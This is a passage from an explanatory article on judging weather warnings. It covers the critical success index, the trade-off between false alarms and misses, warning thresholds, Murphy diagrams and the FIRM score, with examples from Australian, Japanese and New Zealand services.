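CSI hardly moved, although the warnings had changed a great deal. The service avoided about four false alarms for each additional miss, and at a CSI of 0.25 that ratio leaves the score unchanged. Anyone who considers a miss more than four times as bad as a false alarm would count the change as a loss, unless people became more responsive to warnings.

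With the shopkeeper's costs, people would have had to become about a quarter more likely to act on a warning to make up for the extra misses. That is a lot to expect from a three-percentage-point fall in the false alarm ratio, given that a four-point fall made no significant difference in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. But Brooks and Correia found that advance warnings dropped mainly for the weakest tornadoes, so the extra misses probably did less harm than their number suggests.

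Japan reduced false alarms without missing more floods. Kotani and colleagues report that the success ratio of Japan's flood warnings rose from 17% in 2012 to 41% in 2017, while the hit rate rose from 80% to 95%. For every 100 floods, false alarms fell from about 391 to 137 and hits rose by 15. The Japan Meteorological Agency achieved this partly by basing its warnings on better measures of how rain runs off the ground and collects in rivers. Those measures helped distinguish floods from non-floods, whereas raising the threshold only trades false alarms for missed floods.

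### Complaints after a storm

Public complaints about over-warning usually follow a single event. In April 2026, parts of New Zealand declared states of emergency before Cyclone Vaianu, and many places then escaped the worst. *Severe weather warnings aren't predictions* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spinoff, describes people immediately asking whether they had cancelled their plans for nothing. It argues that they were judging the warnings by what happened rather than by what could reasonably have happened. When a storm turns out to be mild, unneeded preparation is easy to see, but nobody notices a failure to prepare.

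This is a fair defence of any one warning, but a service that always warns could use it too. Judging whether a threshold is too low requires a long record rather than one mild storm. If a service says it warns at a 30% risk, the event should follow at least 30% of its warnings. A much lower share would mean that its probabilities are too high.

### Whether stating the probability helps

People can judge whether floods occur as often as a service forecasts only if they know the probability it gave. If 20 warnings each gave a 20% chance of flooding and four floods followed, the forecasts were accurate, but people who didn't know the probability would see 16 mistakes.

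LeClerc and Joslyn tested this by showing some groups the chance of frost alongside the advice. With the aid's threshold at 20%, adding the probability raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average cost per night from $1,050 to $991. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance. Stating the probability helped more than raising the threshold to 30%, without making the advice worse.

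Earlier studies support the same conclusion. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite research in which people made better decisions when given numerical risks as well as a best-guess forecast, though they still did not gain the full possible benefit. Roulston and Smith also favour publishing probabilities, because this spares forecasters from guessing how users will react to false alarms.

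However, a low probability can discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of the road-salting task, salting was worth its cost when the risk was 17% or more. On nights with a risk of 17% to 23%, students who saw both the advice and the probability left the roads unsalted more than half the time, about as often as students who saw neither. Those who saw both made better decisions overall, mainly because they wasted less salt on nights with lower risks. In another version without stated probabilities, explaining the cost-loss calculation behind the advice to some students improved neither their decisions nor their trust.

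## Scores and warning rules built on a fixed level of risk

Suppose a weather service weighs missed floods against false alarms and decides to warn whenever the risk is at least 20%. If it judges its forecasters by CSI, they may score best by warning at 10% or 35% instead. Other common scores have the same defect, and each is highest at its own threshold.

### The threshold behind each score

The table gives, for each score, the probability above which a yes forecast improves the expected score. Taggart and colleagues give the rules for the Peirce score and the extreme dependency score, which Stephenson and colleagues proposed in 2008 for rare events. The last two columns apply each rule to the rarer-event version of the hypothetical cases (102 events in 9,082).

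| Score | Forecast yes above | Threshold here | Warnings at the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| CSI | CSI/(1+CSI) | 11.8% | 93 |
| F2 | F2/5 | 6.0% | 313 |
| Peirce score | base rate | 1.1% | 1,043 |
| Extreme dependency score | 0 | 0 | 9,082 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, yet the best number of warnings ranges from none to one in every case.

One more yes forecast, issued when the event has probability q, raises the hit rate by q/(number of events) on average and the false alarm rate by (1−q)/(number of non-events). The Peirce score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, so it improves on average if q is above the base rate. The Gerrity score, a popular measure for warnings with several levels, equals the Peirce score when there are only two categories. The extreme dependency score depends only on the hits, the number of events and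 the total number of cases, so false alarms do not lower it. Its inventors advise using it only after adjusting the forecasts to a frequency bias of 1.

A service that aimed to maximise its Peirce score would warn of a one-in-a-hundred event at a risk just above 1%. Its threshold would also change over time, because nobody knows the final base rate in advance. According to Taggart and colleagues, a forecaster with no knowledge of the climate should set the threshold at (events so far + 1)/(cases so far + 2). This gives 5% after 58 days with two events, and 2% after 90 more days without an event. They note that a moving threshold would suit a department that must spend its protection budget each year or risk a cut, but a service should choose such a rule deliberately rather than adopt it as a side effect of using a score.

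### Targets for fire-weather warnings

Numerical targets can distort warnings too. In 2022, Taggart and colleagues reported that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's annual targets for fire-weather warnings in each region were a hit rate of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4. A service that exactly met both would have a frequency bias of 1.17 and a CSI of 0.48.

With well-calibrated forecasts, warning at a risk of about 30% is a workable way to start the year. But suppose late in the year a region has 16 hits, 4 misses and 12 false alarms. Its hit rate of 0.80 is above the target, but its false alarm ratio of 0.43 is too high. Two more hits with no further false alarms would lower the ratio to an acceptable 0.40, and the region could miss three more events and still meet the hit-rate target. One more false alarm would raise the number of extra hits needed from two to four.

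The forecaster's best strategy is now to warn only when dangerous fire weather is almost certain. A day with a 60% risk might get no warning, although the same risk would easily have justified one a few months earlier. The targets are also harder to meet where dangerous fire weather is rarer, and regions that already meet them easily have little reason to improve.

### Why CSI is not a proper score

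Researchers often use CSI to grade probability forecasts by fixing a threshold, say 30%, and counting every forecast at or above it as a yes. Suppose a forecaster's CSI so far is 0.25, which makes a yes worthwhile at any risk above 20%. If the forecaster believes today's risk is 25%, reporting 30% gives a better expected score than reporting 25%, because only the 30% forecast counts as a yes.

Understating the risk can also improve the expected score. For example, if the fixed threshold is 10% and the forecaster believes the risk is 15%, the forecaster does better by stating a probability below 10%. Loveday and colleagues conclude that CSI is not a proper score for probability forecasts, because the forecaster must sometimes choose between honesty and the best expected score.

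Weighting false alarms and misses according to the warning threshold removes the conflict. For a threshold of 30%, each false alarm gets a penalty of 0.3 and each miss a penalty of 0.7. If the forecaster believes the probability of the event is p, the expected penalty is 0.3(1−p) for a yes and 0.7p for a no. A yes has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above 30%, so forecasters get the best expected score by applying the threshold to the probability they actually believe.

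### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram plots this kind of penalty for every threshold t from 0 to 100%. At each t, the penalty is 2t for a false alarm and 2(1−t) for a miss. The height of the curve is the average penalty per case, so lower is better. This height is proportional to the avoidable loss of a user who acts on the forecasts and has a cost-loss ratio of t.

The next table compares the original 1,000 calibrated forecasts with a version that doubles every probability, capped at 100%. Both have the same best CSI, 0.367.

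| User's threshold | Warnings, calibrated | Warnings, doubled | Murphy value, calibrated | Murphy value, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 400 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 15% | 170 | 400 | 0.078 | 0.101 |
| 25% | 170 | 170 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 40% | 70 | 170 | 0.092 | 0.112 |
| 55% | 30 | 170 | 0.079 | 0.133 |

Doubling the probabilities doesn't affect users who act at 5% or 25%, because they get the same warnings from both versions, but it raises the losses of the other three users.

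The area under the whole curve is the mean Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for a non-event). The Brier score therefore weights all thresholds equally, while other proper scores weight them differently. If one system's curve is never above another's, that system does at least as well on every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which thresholds matter most.

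### Where performance diagrams mislead

Loveday and colleagues tested the Brier score on their simulated systems, whose best CSI values appeared earlier.

| System | Best CSI | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal (true probabilities) | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| Under (halved) | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| Jitter (random noise added) | 0.178 | 0.108 |
| Over (doubled) | 0.214 | 0.125 |

On a performance diagram, Ideal, Under and Over trace the same curve, and Jitter looks worst. Over has the worst Brier score. For users who act at about 20%, Jitter is better than both Under and Over. A service that recalibrates its forecasts could turn Over into Ideal but could not remove Jitter's noise, so the performance diagram is misleading only when it is used to judge the forecasts as issued.

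The real data were lightning forecasts for the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The forecasts came from an automated system, from meteorologists who edited that system's output to make the official forecasts, and from a research version of the Bureau's thunderstorm guidance. The research version was clearly best, but the performance and reliability diagrams did not show which of the other two was better overall.

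The Murphy diagram showed that the official forecasts for the next day were worse than the automated ones for people who act at probabilities of 22% to 29%, and as good or better at all other thresholds. Loveday and colleagues trace the worst point, at 28%, to an editing habit. When the Bureau's outlook called thunderstorms "possible", which means a chance below 29.5%, meteorologists cut higher probabilities to just under 30%. This helped users with thresholds of 30% or more, because the automated system forecast thunderstorms too often, but users with thresholds just below 30% still got the false alarms.

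### The FIRM score

A service with a stated threshold needs only the penalties at that threshold. Taggart and colleagues based their "fixed risk multicategorical" (FIRM) score on this idea.

1. Decide how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and write the ratio as α/(1−α). If a miss is three times as bad, α is 0.75.
2. Warn whenever the probability of the event is above 1−α, in this case 25%.
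3. Afterwards, charge α for each miss and 1−α for each false alarm. Hits and correct negatives cost nothing, and the lowest average is best.

In the cost-loss model, 1−α is the cost-loss ratio.

For the 1,000 cases with α at 0.75, a threshold of 0.3 gives 97 false alarms and 29 misses, for a total penalty of 0.25 × 97 + 0.75 × 29 = 46. The total is 51 at a threshold of 0.5 and 80.5 at 0.1. The rule's threshold of 0.25 gives the same warnings as 0.3, so it also has the lowest penalty. Unlike the threshold with the best CSI, the FIRM threshold would stay the same if discrimination weakened.

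When there are several warning levels, FIRM weights the penalties at each level by that level's importance and adds them up. Taggart and colleagues tried this on next-day rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales over two years. They set α at 0.75 and gave errors at 100 mm four times the weight of errors at 50 mm. The table, calculated from their counts, compares an automated forecast with the official one, which meteorologists edited.

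| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bias, more than 50 mm | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| CSI, more than 50 mm | 0.313 | 0.328 |
| Frequency bias, more than 100 mm | 0.42 | 1.92 |
| CSI, more than 100 mm | 0.200 | 0.243 |
| FIRM penalty from misses | 483 | 281 |
| FIRM penalty from false alarms | 72 | 287 |
| Total FIRM penalty | 555 | 567 |

The official forecasts had a higher CSI at both levels, but the automated forecasts had a slightly lower FIRM penalty. The difference in FIRM could easily be due to chance, and the split between misses and false alarms is more informative. Misses accounted for 87% of the penalty for the automated forecasts but only half of the penalty for the official forecasts.

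The official forecasts scored best when Taggart and colleagues converted them to warnings at a stated probability of 34% instead of 25%, which improved the score by 7%. The automated forecasts scored best at 16%, a gain of 3%. The official probabilities were therefore too high and the automated ones too low. With these new thresholds, the official forecasts scored marginally better than the automated ones, but the researchers chose the thresholds using the same data they scored.

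FIRM can also reduce the penalty for near misses, such as 49 mm of rain after a warning for 50 mm. The best warning rule then depends on how far the rain might exceed the event threshold as well as on the probability that it does.

A service can vary the threshold with lead time if it has a reason to. For the New South Wales data, Taggart and colleagues assumed that withdrawing an early warning was 15 times as bad as giving no early warning before a standard one. With a standard threshold of 25% one day ahead, the best threshold two days ahead was 35% for the automated forecasts and 40% for the official ones.

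### Working out the risk level a service already uses

Many services have never stated an α, but their records can give a rough idea of it. Taggart and colleagues tested the obvious estimate, false alarms/(false alarms + misses), on simulated, perfectly calibrated forecasts and found it badly biased, especially for rare events and inaccurate forecasts. The estimate assumes that false alarms and misses carry the same total penalty.

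They got better results from signal detection theory, with two bell curves of equal width. At the point where the forecaster only just decides to warn, the odds of the event are

τ = [φ(z(hit rate)) / φ(z(false alarm rate))] × (events / non-events),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The implied threshold is τ/(1+τ), and α is 1/(1+τ).

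Finley's tornado record gives τ = 0.12, so he was in effect forecasting a tornado whenever the risk exceeded about 11%, as if a miss were eight times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious estimate, dividing his 72 false alarms by his 23 misses, would make a miss only three times as bad and put the threshold at 24%.

For the New South Wales forecasts of more than 50 mm, the bell-curve method gives an α of 0.75 for the automated system and 0.89 for the official one. Taggart and colleagues think both may be too high by 0.05 to 0.1. The estimates also depend on the service having applied one threshold throughout, and forecasters trying to meet an annual target may not have done so.

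### Different risk levels for different severities

The 2022 version of FIRM uses the same α for every warning level. Taggart and colleagues advised public services against varying α between levels, partly because a forecaster could then find the top warning and no warning almost equally good, and the middle level worse than both.

In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) offer a way to vary it coherently. In their example, the residents of a fictitious river town judge how bad each kind of error would be.

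| River height | Main consequence | Miss relative to false alarm | Warn above | Warning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Low causeway floods | 1 | 50% | Yellow | 1 |
| 4 m | School closes | 3 | 25% | Orange | 3 |
| 6 m | A third of the town is cut off | 4 | 20% | Red | 10 |

The forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding each height, and the service issues the highest warning whose condition is met. Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 15%. The first two are high enough and the third is not, so the town gets an orange warning. If the river then peaks at 3.5 m, the orange level was a false alarm, and the penalty is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it peaks at 6.5 m, the service missed a red event, and the penalty is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

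Each category includes everything more severe, which prevents a fault that Taggart and Wilke find in some other risk matrices. Suppose a service warns at 10% and treats moderate, severe and extreme floods as separate categories. It would warn for an 11% chance of a moderate flood and no chance of anything worse, but not for a 9% chance of each category, even though the chance of at least a moderate flood would then be 27%. Taggart and Wilke also point out that the UK Met Office's published matrix gives a yellow warning for some "very low likelihood" cells. Taken literally, this would mean a permanent warning, though the Met Office doesn't apply it that way.

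A test of the score used a million simulated days of a heat-warning service. A forecaster who followed the rules had an average penalty of 0.0333. Two others had the same information, but one used thresholds that were too low and the other used thresholds that were too high. Their penalties were about 5% and 6% larger. A fourth followed the rules with much less information about the weather and had a penalty three times as large. In this simulation, better forecasts reduced the penalty far more than exact thresholds did.

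Taggart and Wilke also applied their method to rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. The European Centre's ensemble had the best warning score at each of three lead times, while its single high-resolution forecast on the day did worse than never warning. The demonstration covered only one storm and used warning rules invented for the purpose. Changing the weights changed some of the rankings, so Taggart and Wilke urge services to fix the weights before any evaluation. At a conference in late 2025, they presented a similar example for Tropical Cyclone Alfred, which affected Brisbane that March.

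### Australian heatwave warnings

In *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, Loveday and Carroll (2024) used FIRM to assess the forecasts behind Australia's heatwave warnings for 90 districts over four summers, and found a fault in the service. The Bureau had specified that misses and false alarms were equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50%.

Only the forecasts up to two days ahead beat a policy of never warning. The two-day forecasts predicted 278 severe or extreme district heatwaves in summer 2023–24, but only 86 occurred, a frequency bias of 3.2. Calibrated forecasts of a rare event normally give a bias below 1 at a 50% threshold, so the excess suggested a fault in the forecasts rather than a cautious warning policy. Loveday and Carroll think the likely cause is that the Bureau calibrated its temperature forecasts against one set of gridded observations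 and verified the heatwaves against another.

They corrected the forecasts for each district using the three earlier summers and tested the correction on the fourth. The corrected forecasts scored better from one to six days ahead, and the corrected six-day forecasts scored better than the uncorrected two-day forecasts. The researchers could make this kind of correction because the stated threshold gave them a target. They leave open whether health data would support a threshold other than 50%.

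The public definition is less exact because it gives the area that must be affected but not how probable the heat must be. According to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Heatwave Service Level Specification* (2025), for the 2025–26 season, the Bureau warns when it expects severe or extreme heat to affect at least 10% of a district.

### The case for keeping CSI

FIRM requires someone to decide how bad a miss is, and a public service may have no good estimate. CSI can be calculated without one. Forecasters have used CSI for decades, and it allows rough comparison with older results for the same event and climate. A FIRM score means little without a reference, such as the score for never warning, because its size depends on α and on how common the event is.

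However, choosing the threshold with the best CSI implies that a miss is 1/CSI times as bad as a false alarm. A service should not use CSI to set its threshold unless it would defend that ratio in public.

The highest CSI over all thresholds is still a useful measure of discrimination. Loveday and colleagues cite a result that supports using performance diagrams to compare discrimination. Once two systems have been recalibrated, one has the better performance curve throughout if and only if it has the better Murphy curve throughout. If the performance curves cross, the highest CSI reflects only one point on each, and a different measure of discrimination may rank the systems in the opposite order.

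### What to report beside CSI

A CSI value is much easier to interpret if the report also gives:

- the event threshold and the probability threshold;
- how the forecasters chose the probability threshold, including the score or cost ratio they used and whether they tuned it on separate data;
- the frequency bias, hit rate and false alarm ratio;
- the counts of hits, false alarms and misses, at several probability thresholds if possible;
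- in comparisons of systems with different biases, the scores after a bias adjustment fitted on separate data.

With counts at several thresholds, readers can apply their own weights to misses and false alarms. In the 1,000 cases, the counts would show that a 10% threshold is better than a 30% one for anyone who considers a miss more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.
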